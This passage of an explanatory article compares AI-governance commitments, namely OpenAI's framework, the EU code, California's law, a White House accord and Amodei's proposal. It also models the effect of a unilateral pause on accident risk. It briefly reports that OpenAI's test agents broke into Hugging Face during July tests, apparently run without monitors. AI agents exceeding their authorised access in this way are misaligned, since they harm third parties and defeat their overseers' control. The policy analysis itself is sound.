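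OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to a model's abilities. Its first version set separate thresholds for deployment and further training, which the blogger thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The company began rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was approaching the Critical level. OpenAI says it is improving its rules after an accident, but a company that writes its own rules can also relax them when they become inconvenient.

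Legal duties focus more on models that customers use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its procedures apply only to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internally deployed models that might circumvent oversight. A research prototype under test, like the main model in the July attack, may fall outside both groups. It would count as research under OpenAI's own three stages.

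The EU code goes further in principle, because developers who sign it commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its *systemic risks* (risks of very large-scale harm) acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, but under the EU AI Act the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power applies to models on the European market, so it offers little protection against the risks of a test in a Californian data centre. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems don't fill this gap.

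California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, and tell the state about serious incidents. Unusually, they must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But no official has to approve a training run, a test or a release. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

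On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so an auditor who found a company testing models without monitors could not order the company to stop.

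Amodei has proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally. It would also let regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release.

| Commitment | Decisions it governs | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Training and release | Nobody outside the company |
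| OpenAI's framework | Release and, for the most dangerous models, development | Nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation, whose board committee oversees safety |
| EU code of practice, with the EU AI Act | Development, sale and use | The European Commission, for models on the EU market |
| California's law | Mainly what developers publish and report | Nobody, though the state can seek fines for violations |
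| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | Nobody |
| Amodei's proposal | Training, internal deployment and release | Regulators |

If all these rules had been in force in June 2026, only Amodei's proposal would clearly have given an outsider the power to prevent the July tests. That power would still have depended on whether the proposal's drafters counted a test as training or internal deployment.

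### Is it worth waiting alone?

Anthropic weakened its pledge because of competition. If a careful developer pauses and its rivals don't, the rivals will soon offer equally dangerous models, and the careful developer will have lost customers, income and influence over how the industry behaves. Amodei still rejects a complete halt on similar grounds, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

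Mathur reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after it first sold shares to the public, so it also has new investors to satisfy.

How much a developer achieves by pausing alone depends on where the danger comes from. Criminals who want a model that can write a computer virus can use a rival's model instead, so the pause protects hardly anyone. But pausing does prevent accidents with the developer's own models. If OpenAI had stopped its tests on 5 July and not resumed them, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face, whatever its competitors were doing.

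Suppose two developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident with their next model, and six weeks of safety work would halve that chance. If neither waits, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.8 percent. If one waits, it falls to about 7.4 percent, and if both wait, to about 4.9 percent. One developer waiting alone therefore achieves about half the reduction that both would achieve by waiting. That benefit shrinks if the rival responds by hurrying, and disappears if hurrying raises the rival's risk to about 7.5 percent.

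A promise that lapses under competition has the opposite defect. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer promised to pause only when it had such a lead, the promise would bind at most one of them, and none when the race was close, which is when they have the strongest reason to cut corners. The title of Transformer's article on the change, *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), was too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused voluntarily within the year. But they were free not to, so people who rely on such pauses as a safeguard can't be sure of one next time.

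Developers could instead promise to pause if their rivals do. This would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing, but each company would need a way to check on the others. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to employees', and they could confirm that a training run had stopped.

A law that applied to every American developer would still not bind their competitors in China, whose models Amodei estimates are six to 12 months behind. If American developers delayed each new generation of models by six weeks and Chinese developers never slowed down, the lead would be gone after four to nine generations. Someone who fears Chinese leadership more than accidents will find that loss unacceptable. Someone with the opposite priorities could reply that several well-used delays are valuable, and that the lead can't improve safety unless developers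 use some of it for such delays.

For now, Anthropic itself decides whether to restart training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Under the law Amodei proposes, a regulator could also keep the training from starting, even if the company were satisfied.
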